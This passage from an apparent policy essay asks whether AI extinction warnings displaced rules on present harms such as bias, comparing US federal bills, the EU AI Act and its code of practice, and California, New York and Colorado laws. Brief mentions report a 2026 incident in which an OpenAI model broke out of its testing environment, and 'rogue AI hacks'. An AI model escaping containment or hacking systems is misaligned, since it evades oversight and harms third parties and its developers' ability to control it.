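The bills' liability provisions come closest to what critics of the industry have asked for. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If an AI agent broke into a company's system, the company would have a clear claim. A rejected job applicant might have a harder time, since a court would have to decide whether a low score was the model's action or the employer's decision. The rule would still answer Bender's complaint that talk of dangerous machines lets their makers avoid blame,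 because a developer could not escape liability by saying it had not intended the model's action. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, developers would pay civil penalties sought by federal or state attorneys general, and the sponsors' summary mentions no new claim for the people harmed.

Lawyers are already testing existing law on the same point. Duball reports that after the summer's breakouts, they filed a class action against OpenAI under a California computer-crime law, arguing that the model's autonomy was no defense. The suit suggests that worry about uncontrolled models can lead people to use older laws instead of waiting for new ones, which some critics feared they would do.

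### State laws under the bills

The treatment of state law changed more than anything else in 2026. The June draft would have imposed a three-year block on state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models. It exempted laws on how people use AI, so a state could still regulate employers that screen applicants with software. But a state rule requiring developers to check their training data for bias might have been blocked.

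The July bill was narrower and would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. It was aimed mainly at frontier-safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. General laws, rules for employers and other users of AI, and laws protecting minors would have stayed in force. Teachout's warning that the industry wanted federal law to displace state law was therefore correct about preemption, but this version mainly threatened frontier-safety laws.

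By December, none of the three bills overrode stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy speaks of leaving room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

The alarm of September may have helped to remove preemption. On September 16 a coalition told Senate leaders that Congress should not trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards. Its letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), also asked for binding government standards and independent audits. The signers included the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, but also Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Cause, which have long worked on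 more immediate abuses by companies and governments. If the coalition did help, people worried about extinction and people worried about consumers strengthened each other's position.

The letter also shows what the consumer groups gave up, at least that day. They signed a warning about "plausibly existential risks" and demands that concerned advanced models. Safety requirements for children's chatbots appear near the end, among other measures that deserve attention, and bias is not among the demands. Signing may have taken nothing from their other work, since an organization can sign many letters. It would be diversion if their lobbyists spent the autumn on frontier bills instead of, say, a bill about lending software. Their staff plans for the year would be better evidence of that than the letter.

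### Why bias dropped out after 2023

The two White House agreements are unusually comparable because both were voluntary and five of the six companies that signed in 2026, all but xAI, had also made the 2023 commitments. Those five companies promised research on bias and privacy in 2023 but only controls on their models in 2026.

Extinction warnings alone do not explain that change. They were also prominent in 2023, yet both the commitments and Biden's order that year dealt with bias, which suggests that such warnings do not reliably push present harms out of federal policy.

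The warnings of 2026 came with real breakouts and reached far more people than the earlier ones, so they could have had an effect that the earlier ones lacked. But the White House had dropped bias from its AI policy 20 months before Coxon resigned, when Trump revoked Biden's order. Having discarded the earlier provisions on discrimination, the administration was unlikely to ask companies for new ones in September 2026, whatever anyone said about extinction.

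That explanation works less well for Congress. Schiff, Trahan, Jacobs and Beyer are Democrats, so Trump's views on discrimination do not explain what they put in their bills. They may have left bias out to attract Republican votes, or because they thought frontier models needed a law of their own. Democrats had also been proposing separate bills on biased software for years. The best known, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, would make companies assess the effects of their automated decision systems. Its sponsors introduced it in 2019 and have reintroduced it several times without getting a floor vote. It had stalled four years before the extinction statement, so the statement cannot have caused it to stall, though later warnings could have made it harder to revive.

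The alarm in September did not remove a provision on bias from the FRONTIER Act, because neither the June draft nor the July bill contained one. The stronger case for diversion concerns work, since the June draft included a duty to disclose AI-related layoffs and the July bill did not. Jobs were also the AI issue that Americans found most compelling in the 2025 message test. All bills pending in this Congress expire when it ends in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to decide what to reintroduce. If they reintroduce the frontier bill without the layoff duty, their reasons would be better evidence of diversion than the texts.

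## What European Union and state laws cover

Unlike the American federal texts, the EU's AI Act allows a before-and-after comparison, because its drafting began two years before the pause letter and ended at the height of the debate. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021. The member states' governments agreed on their version in December 2022, and the European Parliament voted on its version in June 2023, two weeks after the extinction statement. Negotiators for the three institutions settled the final text in December 2023. California and New York acted later and passed separate laws for frontier models and for present harms.

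### How the AI Act's drafts changed

The Commission's proposal was almost entirely about present harms. It would have banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by public authorities, and classified others as *high-risk*, including software that screens job applicants, scores credit, allocates public benefits or predicts who will commit a crime. Companies selling high-risk systems would have had to check their data for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight. The Dutch benefits software would have been high-risk. The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models.

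| | Commission, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment of effects on fundamental rights | None | Nearly all organizations that use high-risk systems | Public bodies, providers of public services, and users of AI in credit scoring and in life and health insurance |
| Exemption from high-risk status | None | Systems on the list that pose no significant risk | Systems that do minor or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people |
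| Live face recognition by police in public | Banned, with exceptions | Banned | Banned, with exceptions |
| Emotion recognition | Mainly a duty to inform people | Banned in policing, border control, work and education | Banned in work and education |
| Right to an explanation of a decision | None | Yes | Yes, for most high-risk systems |
| General-purpose models | No separate rules | Transparency, safeguards against illegal content, summaries of copyrighted training data | Transparency and copyright duties for most, plus risk management for the most advanced |

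While warnings of existential risk were at their most prominent, Parliament voted 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, to greatly expand the protections against present harms. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* lists further additions, such as a ban on scraping facial images from the internet to build databases, and high-risk status for software that decides who can get health or life insurance. ECNL, a civil-liberties group, welcomed the result in *Big win for fundamental rights* (2023) as a significant improvement on the Commission's text.

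Members had prepared much of this before ChatGPT was released. In June 2022 Brando Benifei, one of the two members leading Parliament's work on the law, called the rights assessment "a crucial point that is missing" from the proposal, Agence Europe reported. The vote a year later therefore shows that the warnings did not stop an expansion already under way, but not that they encouraged it.

Negotiators kept the rights assessment in the final law but narrowed it. Before using a high-risk system, an organization has to describe how and for how long it will use the system, who is likely to be affected and what harm they might suffer. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and how those affected can complain, and then send the results to a regulator. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, this duty applies to public bodies and to the other users in the table's last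 column. A tax authority scoring benefit claims therefore has to do the assessment, while a private employer screening applicants only has to meet other duties for high-risk systems. Parliament had also wanted organizations to involve representatives of the people affected, but the final article doesn't require this.

The exemption from high-risk status lets a company decide for itself that its product is not high-risk. For example, a program that puts résumés into a common format does a narrow procedural task and could be exempt, even though hiring is on the high-risk list. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, so a program that ranks applicants by their personal characteristics would remain high-risk. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III* explains that the company has to document its reasoning before selling the product and register it, and that regulators can ask for the documents.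 The risk is that companies will describe products as preparatory when they in fact decide the outcome, and that no regulator will ask to see the documents.

Extinction warnings are a poor explanation for either change. In December 2022, three months before the pause letter, the member states' governments proposed to exempt systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Their version had no rights assessment and gave the police more freedom to use face recognition. On each point the final Act lies between the governments' position and Parliament's, which is what ordinary bargaining would have produced.

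The case that existential risk diverted negotiators' time is somewhat stronger, since the same people handled the whole law. The committee report on the Act (European Parliament, 2023) names Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache as joint leaders for the consumer protection and civil liberties committees. In April 2023 they and ten colleagues responded to the pause letter. They disagreed with its more alarmist statements but accepted that very powerful AI needed political attention, and they promised rules for it within the Act.

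Those rules became one of the hardest subjects in the negotiations. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for the models that underlie products such as ChatGPT, and for a time the dispute threatened the whole law. In the last round of talks, over three days in December, negotiators spent much of a session of about 22 hours on these models before turning to police surveillance. Parliament then gave up its complete ban on live face recognition. Tired negotiators may have conceded more than they otherwise would have, but national governments had wanted exceptions for the police since 2021 and had the votes to insist on them. France, Germany and Italy were also trying to protect European developers from regulation, so at least part of the delay came from resistance to frontier rules rather than enthusiasm for them.

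### Thresholds and fines

The final Act has two main tracks. The high-risk track depends on what a system is for, so it can apply to a simple program that ranks job applicants. The other track covers general-purpose models, and its strictest duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, which roughly means a danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The European Commission can add other models to the group and change the threshold. Providers of models in this group have to test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

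| | Banned uses | High-risk systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | None | None | 10²⁵ operations for the strictest duties |
| Highest fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | €15 million or 3% | €15 million or 3% |
| Main enforcer | National authorities | National authorities | European Commission |
| Start of duties | February 2025 | Postponed to December 2027 or later | August 2025 |

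For large companies, the limit is the higher of the two figures. A company with worldwide turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €700 million for a banned use and up to €300 million for violating the main duties on either of the other tracks. The heaviest penalties, listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*, are for present harms such as social scoring, not for violations of frontier safety duties.

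The maximum fines for high-risk systems fell between drafts. In 2021 the Commission proposed fines of up to 6 percent of turnover for violating the rules on data quality, the proposal's main safeguard against biased training data, and up to 4 percent for most other violations. Both limits are now 3 percent. The maximum for banned uses rose from 6 to 7 percent over the same period.

By late 2026 the difference in timing mattered more than the difference in fines. Duties for general-purpose models had applied for more than a year, and the Commission had been able to fine their providers since August. Employers in the EU still had no duties in force under the high-risk track. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment that postponed those duties also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect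 on December 2, so the EU was still adding present-harm provisions, though of a different kind from the ones it delayed.

### How discrimination became optional in the code of practice

The Act leaves it to a code of practice to explain how a company should manage systemic risk. Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted the code, and the Commission published the final version on July 10, 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that declines must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) concerns only the most advanced models, and not the products that other companies build with them. Every signatory has to assess four risks:

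- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

The first draft, from November 2024, listed six risks, including large-scale discrimination. The second draft had two tiers of risks, and rights groups complained that it made considering discrimination optional. The third, from March 2025, included discrimination and privacy in a list of risks that companies could choose to consider.

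*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital-rights group the Center for Democracy and Technology, traces the change to a narrow reading of the Act. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models. On the narrow reading, a harm qualifies only if such capabilities cause it. That includes helping someone design a virus, since the risk grows with a model's knowledge of biology, but excludes discrimination, because a small, outdated model can be as biased as a new one.

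CDT has a good reply, since an introductory passage of the Act gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk. Including them also makes sense, because if a thousand employers build hiring tools on the same model, they may all reject the same people. A small model with few users could not have that effect. The narrow reading is still defensible as law, because introductory passages help interpret EU legislation but cannot override its definitions.

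Civil-society groups that had taken part in the drafting made a different objection in a joint letter published by CDT. They said the draft departed from the international scientific report on AI safety, which treats scams, biased output and privacy violations as well-established harms of general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio led that report and also chaired one of the code's working groups.

The final code partly reversed the earlier change. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. A company must therefore consider whether its model could discriminate on a large scale, but it can stop there if it concludes that the risk is not systemic, whereas it must always treat loss of control as a systemic risk.

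The drafters' statement, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, describes the chapter as a way to comply with one subset of the duties for general-purpose models. That is a fair defense of leaving biased hiring to the Act's high-risk rules, which address it directly. The defense was stronger in July 2025, when companies expected the high-risk duties to start within 13 months.

The code is the clearest example in EU law of a present harm being dropped while frontier risks were kept. Discrimination was on the draft list of systemic risks but was later removed, so the people affected lost a proposed protection. People worried about extinction had some influence on the code. Bengio, who led one working group, had signed the extinction statement, but Marietje Schaake, the former member of Parliament who led another, is best known as a critic of technology companies' power. Without concern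 about the most advanced models, the code would probably have had no list of systemic risks at all.

The reaction of Elon Musk's company xAI fits the critics' account better. It signed the safety chapter but not the rest of the code, and it called the copyright provisions an overreach. It thus accepted duties about loss of control while refusing duties to the people whose work it uses, which put frontier safety ahead of a present grievance. However, most other leading developers signed all three chapters, and Meta signed none.

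### California's frontier law and its neighbors

California has passed laws of both kinds at nearly the same time. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the first American state law on frontier AI safety, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin (2025), a law firm's summary, describes it as a milder successor to a bill Newsom had vetoed the year before. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ operations must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and send summaries of their assessments to the state. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. It defines catastrophic risk much as the FRONTIER Act does.

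SB 53 has gaps even for the events that worry its supporters. Amendments to the bill limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its testing environment. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, considered the omission a mistake. The narrowed definition is a likely reason the law did not apply, since nobody was killed or injured.

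Within about two weeks of SB 53, California also adopted or put into force several present-harm provisions:

| Measure | What it requires | Who can enforce it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models (SB 53) | Safety plans, incident reports | Attorney general, up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| Companion chatbots (SB 243) | Steps to prevent suicide, reminders to minors that they are talking to software | People who are harmed | In force, strengthened in 2026 |
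| Sexual deepfakes (AB 621) | Makes people who knowingly help to distribute them liable | Victims and public prosecutors | In force |
| Employment discrimination rules | No discriminatory use of automated decision systems; four years of records | Civil-rights agency and injured workers | In force since October 2025 |
| Privacy rules on automated decisions | Notice, an explanation and often a way to opt out | Privacy agency and attorney general | In force; these duties start in January 2027 |

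Someone harmed by a chatbot or a deepfake can sue directly, while only the attorney general can enforce SB 53's rules for developers. SB 53 carries larger fines, but it mainly requires companies to write plans, follow them and report, whereas the employment rules forbid discrimination itself. California's provisions on present harms are legally at least as strong as its frontier-safety law.

They are also incomplete. The privacy agency spent years on its rules, then narrowed them in 2025 after business groups and Newsom objected to earlier drafts. The rules now apply only when software replaces or nearly replaces a human decision. An employer who has a manager review each automated rejection may not be covered by them, but is still covered by the discrimination rules. The objections were mostly about cost and did not appear to involve extinction risk.

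Another law Newsom signed in October 2025, AB 316, is relevant to the argument that extinction talk shifts blame from companies to machines. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system acted autonomously. Legislators had heard about uncontrollable AI for three years, and they responded by making it harder for its makers to escape blame. The critics' prediction was wrong in this case, though one law cannot show how judges and juries think.

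### The laws of September 2026

A more demanding test came after Jacob Coxon published his posts on September 8, 2026. The California legislature had finished its work on August 31 after passing dozens of AI bills, and Newsom had until the end of September to sign or veto them. The posts came too late to influence what the legislature passed, but they could have influenced which bills Newsom signed.

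On September 30, the day after the White House accord, Newsom signed four laws on AI at work. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes the most important, SB 947, which forbids employers to discipline or dismiss someone solely on the basis of an automated system. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the result with other relevant information. The Dutch civil servants had no such information. According to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026), the employer must also tell the worker afterward that software was involved, and the worker can ask what data the employer used. No other state has such a ban. SB 947 does not apply to hiring.

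The other three restrict surveillance in workplace bathrooms, restrict tools that infer employees' emotions, and require employers to disclose when AI is behind a mass layoff. This disclosure requirement resembles the one that Obernolte and Trahan left out of their federal bill in July. Newsom's package also included health care measures. Tobey and colleagues describe one that requires developers of software for diagnosis and treatment to try to find and reduce foreseeable bias.

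Newsom vetoed an earlier version of SB 947 in 2025, when extinction was much less in the news, and signed the new one three weeks into the largest wave of extinction warnings so far. If such warnings diverted attention from present harms, we would expect the reverse. The comparison is imperfect because the bill had changed, and because a governor in conflict with the White House had political reasons to side with workers. His statement on signing the package, printed in *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), began with a joke about the lack of "super intelligence" in the White House. At the least, the warnings did not prevent him from acting on present harms such as bathroom cameras.

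The rules for children's chatbots are even stricter. SB 1119, which Newsom signed two days after Coxon's posts, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to assess the risks to children and undergo independent audits. Under SB 1119, children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can also sue, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). SB 53 has no audit requirement, so California now requires outside checks on companion chatbots but not on frontier models that might help make a weapon. Two other laws set up a system of state-recognized AI auditors. If those auditors learn to examine models for both bias and dangerous capabilities, California will have built one of the shared remedies that Brauner and Chan proposed.

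Merchant (2026), a critic of the AI industry, welcomed the package in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* but noted that it contained some of the *only* such protections in the country. He quotes Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center, who compared employers' use of monitoring and management software to the "wild west". Her complaint supports misallocation in one sense, because very few rules had addressed a problem that affects millions of workers. It doesn't show that rules would have come sooner if nobody had talked about extinction.

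### Who pushed for California's laws

Different groups campaigned for the two kinds of measure. In California, a bill's sponsors are the groups that propose it and campaign for it. An analysis by the California Legislature lists three for SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 947 and the law on layoff notices, which Senator Jerry McNerney and a colleague carried. The state Chamber of Commerce opposed both. The unions lobbied on dismissals and the Secure AI Project on catastrophes, and probably neither would have taken up the other's cause if its own had not existed.

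If anyone had to choose between working on existential risk and working on present harms, it was legislators and their staff. Staff of the Assembly's privacy committee had to analyze both SB 53 and SB 947, and the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, also wrote the 2025 law on sexual deepfakes. But the California legislature is unusually productive and sent Newsom roughly 900 bills in 2025, so a bill on one subject need not displace a bill on the other. A better sign of diversion would be a present-harm bill that the privacy committee postponed because its staff were busy with SB 53, but the public analyses contain no such case.

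Encode doesn't fit neatly into either camp. Students founded it in 2020 to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with software that predicted defendants' behavior, because they feared the software would be racially biased. Encode later took up catastrophic risk and helped to sponsor SB 53. If Encode now spends less time on criminal justice, its work on catastrophic risk could have diverted attention from present harms. The change also shows how a group can apply its experience with one kind of AI harm to another.

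### New York's RAISE Act

New York's frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the amendments in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul objected to broad duties "without adequate specificity" and brought the law closer to California's.

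Like SB 53, the RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety plans, and it uses the same computing and revenue thresholds. They must also register with a new office in the state's financial regulator, and frontier developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for one violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines ten times as high. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that the public will not be able to obtain the incident reports under the state's records law. This limits how much accountability the law can provide, which matters to people on both sides of the dispute.

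New York addresses present harms through separate laws on many subjects. Since November 2025, companies that offer AI companions have had to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and remind users that they are not talking to a person, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Another state law requires advertisers to disclose when they use AI-generated performers. But New York has no statewide equivalent of California's rules on automated employment decisions, and biased hiring tools in New York fall mainly under general discrimination law.

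Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers to get a yearly bias audit of software that screens job candidates. Fines are $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. In December 2025 the state comptroller found the enforcement ineffective. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the comptroller's auditors found 17 in the same group. A large frontier developer could owe 2,000 times as much as an employer for a first violation, though the developer is far richer and an employer's fines can accumulate daily.

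On November 17, 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The bias-audit law has never had a comparable team, but the city council passed that law in 2021, and city officials chose to rely mostly on complaints. If James staffed the new unit with lawyers from the civil-rights bureau, that would be direct evidence of diversion, which the texts of the laws cannot provide. If she hired new lawyers, and they also took cases about chatbots or hiring software, the RAISE Act would have increased the state's capacity to deal with present harms.

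Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Senate, and Alex Bores, a former software engineer, sponsored it in the Assembly. Neither came from a separate extinction lobby. Before he took up frontier models, Gounardes had completed his best-known law on a present harm, the state's 2024 law against addictive social media feeds for children, though one legislator's record cannot rule out that the two issues competed for his time.

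AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts only three states with frontier AI laws: California, New York and Illinois, where most duties start in 2027. The law firm Fisher Phillips contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws and proposals, which concern bias, discrimination or consumer deception. Illinois also has a law against discriminatory use of AI in employment, in force since January 2026, and another that restricts AI therapy. So the three states that have acted on catastrophic risk are also among the most active on present harms. Their voters and legislators are probably more willing than most to regulate technology of any kind, so the pattern cannot prove that one concern helps the other. But if concern about catastrophe usually displaced concern about bias, present-harm laws should be scarce in these states.

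## Why present-harm rules were repealed, vetoed or postponed

Between January 2025 and July 2026, officials in Washington, London, Denver and Brussels gave up or postponed present-harm commitments that their governments had made while extinction warnings were prominent. In orders, letters and legal texts, they mostly cited cost, competition, "ideological bias" and missing technical standards. None cited the danger of extinction as a reason. Stated reasons can be incomplete or insincere, so it also matters who asked for each repeal, veto or delay and what happened to frontier-safety measures at the same time.

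### The end of Biden's order

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, and signed a replacement three days later. In the replacement, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), he called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He also set a policy to "sustain and enhance" America's global dominance in AI, as quoted in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. According to the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain*, Trump told his advisers to identify anything agencies had done under Biden's order that might stand in the way of this policy.

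Trump revoked the civil rights provisions and the frontier safety reporting duty for developers on the same day. Neither concern gained, which suggests that he was not trading one for the other.

In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced its AI rules for federal agencies. The new rules still required agencies to test systems with a high impact on people and offer a way to appeal, but dropped the explicit duty to find and reduce algorithmic discrimination. The government kept the AI safety institute but renamed it CAISI. These changes therefore weakened protections against discrimination more than they weakened frontier testing or the other safeguards for individuals, which fits the reason Trump gave.

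### Britain's institute gives up bias

The British case comes closer to the critics' account. When the AI Safety Institute launched in November 2023, its stated goal was to "explore all the risks", including social harms, according to eWeek. On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the team's work did not "centre on freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias and discrimination".

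The public body stopped working on bias but continued to work on loss of control. Kyle, the minister responsible, justified keeping that work by citing the international report led by Yoshua Bengio, a safety researcher. He said that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that Britain could not ignore this.

Kyle did not present this as a trade-off. Fortune (2025) reported that he said the new name reflected priorities the team had always had, and that Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, insisted that the focus "from the start has been on security". In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, Kyle added that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge. This offers little reassurance, because the Challenge was a grant competition that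 offered up to £400,000 when it opened in 2023, while the taskforce that became the institute started with £100 million.

The change led to more work on other present harms. Kyle set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. Supporters of frontier safety did not get everything they wanted. Labour had promised in its 2024 election manifesto to bind the developers of the most powerful models by law, but it had still not introduced a bill when Kyle renamed the institute.

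Kyle's announcement came three days after the US vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. Fortune found Kyle's language about growth very similar to the American line. Meyer (2025) noted that the British government signed a major agreement with Anthropic at the same time. Kyle may have dropped both the work on bias and the word "safety" to please Washington and attract AI companies, though no published document confirms that motive.

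People who work on present harms objected. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute criticized the new partnership with the Defence Ministry's laboratory and warned about the use of frontier models in national security. Its complaint was about military priorities, which can displace work on bias even if no one fears extinction.

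### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

Colorado's law lost its central duty before it took effect. The legislature passed the law in May 2024, a year after the extinction statement. The duty would have required companies that build or use AI for important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and housing, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, intended or not.

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the bill but told legislators in a letter that he worried about its effect on an industry "fueling critical technological advancements", The Colorado Sun (2024) reported. Twenty-seven days later, he, the attorney general and the bill's main sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, published a statement promising to revise the law. Local businesses had told them that it could impose "prohibitively high costs", destroy jobs and make it harder to raise capital (State of Colorado (2024)).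 The three also disliked the prospect of 50 different state laws.

The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, had lobbied against the bill. It argued that the definition of AI could cover all software, and that consumers would appeal any decision they disliked because they could not tell whether discrimination had caused it. Workday, whose hiring software is the subject of the age discrimination lawsuit, congratulated Polis on a "critical first step", although it too wanted improvements. Consumer advocates thought the law was already too weak, with a broad exemption for small businesses and another for trade secrets.

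The revision took two years:

- In August 2025, after failing to agree on amendments, legislators postponed the law from February 1 to June 30, 2026, Government Technology reported.
- In December 2025 Trump signed an order that singled out Colorado's law for criticism.
- On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24, and three days later a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, according to Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*.
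- On May 14 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The privacy group EPIC pointed out that the replacement removes the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination and the requirement that companies set up programs to manage the risk. According to CFO Dive, legislators removed every reference to "algorithmic discrimination". The remaining requirements mostly concern disclosure and review. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) explains that a company must tell people when it uses automated decision-making software. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe the software's role in plain language, and the person can correct wrong data and ask for human review. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 a company gets 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed.

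A tenant rejected by software will therefore learn that software was involved and can ask a person to reconsider. But landlords will not have to check beforehand whether the software rejects some groups more often than others. The loss of that duty matters because a biased system can go unnoticed if each applicant sees only their own result.

Colorado had no frontier-safety law, so legislators were not replacing present-harm rules with one. The frontier developer involved was xAI. Its founder, Elon Musk, had signed the pause letter and is a good example of someone who takes extinction seriously and opposes rules on discrimination. But xAI challenged the Colorado law openly in court, arguing that its key term was unconstitutionally vague. That challenge did not depend on talk of extinction distracting anyone.

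Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the rewrite to broader worries about overregulation, citing Trump's campaign against state laws and the EU's agreement to delay its own rules as other signs of those worries. The EU reached that agreement in May 2026, too late to have prompted the committee that recommended the new law. Polis's doubts, the companies' complaints and the promise of revision all date from the spring of 2024, before Trump returned to office.

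### Newsom's two vetoes

In California, a frontier-safety bill, SB 1047, failed first, when Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe and be able to shut their models down, and it would have created a state board to oversee them. Silicon Valley opposed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, one of the bill's sponsors, called the veto a dangerous gamble in a statement that the office of the bill's author published through the California State Senate.

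In his veto message, Newsom (2024) accepted that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them for critical decisions or with sensitive data. It would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, while a smaller and more dangerous one might escape them. He added that he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days. Newsom's decisions that month were the opposite of what we would expect if extinction warnings were crowding out present harms in Sacramento.

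On October 13, 2025, two weeks after signing the frontier AI law SB 53, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act". The bill would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. It would also have barred them from using such software to punish people for joining a union or to infer their religion, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025).

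Newsom said he shared the bill author's concern but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" (quoted by the law firm Ogletree Deakins). Fisher Phillips lists basic scheduling software among its examples of such tools. Businesses had asked for the veto. In the California State Senate's *Veto Request* (2025), one state senator complained that the bill covered low-risk software and decisions in which people took part. The state Chamber of Commerce thanked Newsom for listening to a "broad, diverse coalition" (CalChamber (2025)).

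Newsom made much the same complaint about SB 1047 and SB 7, that they burdened harmless uses along with dangerous ones. SB 53, a milder version of SB 1047, and SB 947, a narrower version of SB 7, each became law one year after he vetoed the original. He seems to have cared more about how much a bill demanded of business than about whether it addressed catastrophes or unfair dismissals.

### Attempts to override state laws

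In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a budget bill. The ban would have stopped states from enforcing rules on biased hiring tools as well as rules on frontier models. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

Trump then tried to do part of this by executive order. Order 14365, of December 11, 2025, created a Justice Department task force to sue states over AI laws and threatened to restrict federal funding to states whose laws the administration considered "onerous", according to Holland & Knight (2025). The order's main example was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which Trump wrote might force models to "produce false results" (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). An earlier draft, leaked that November, had also attacked California's SB 53 as resting on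 speculation about catastrophe, so the administration was evidently not protecting frontier-safety laws at the expense of anti-bias laws.

When the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit the next spring, two of its officials gave different reasons, and neither mentioned catastrophic risk. Harmeet Dhillon, who heads the civil rights division, said that states could not make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology", referring to diversity, equity and inclusion programs. Brett Shumate, who heads the civil division, said that success in the "AI race" depended on removing barriers to innovation (Justice Department (2026)).

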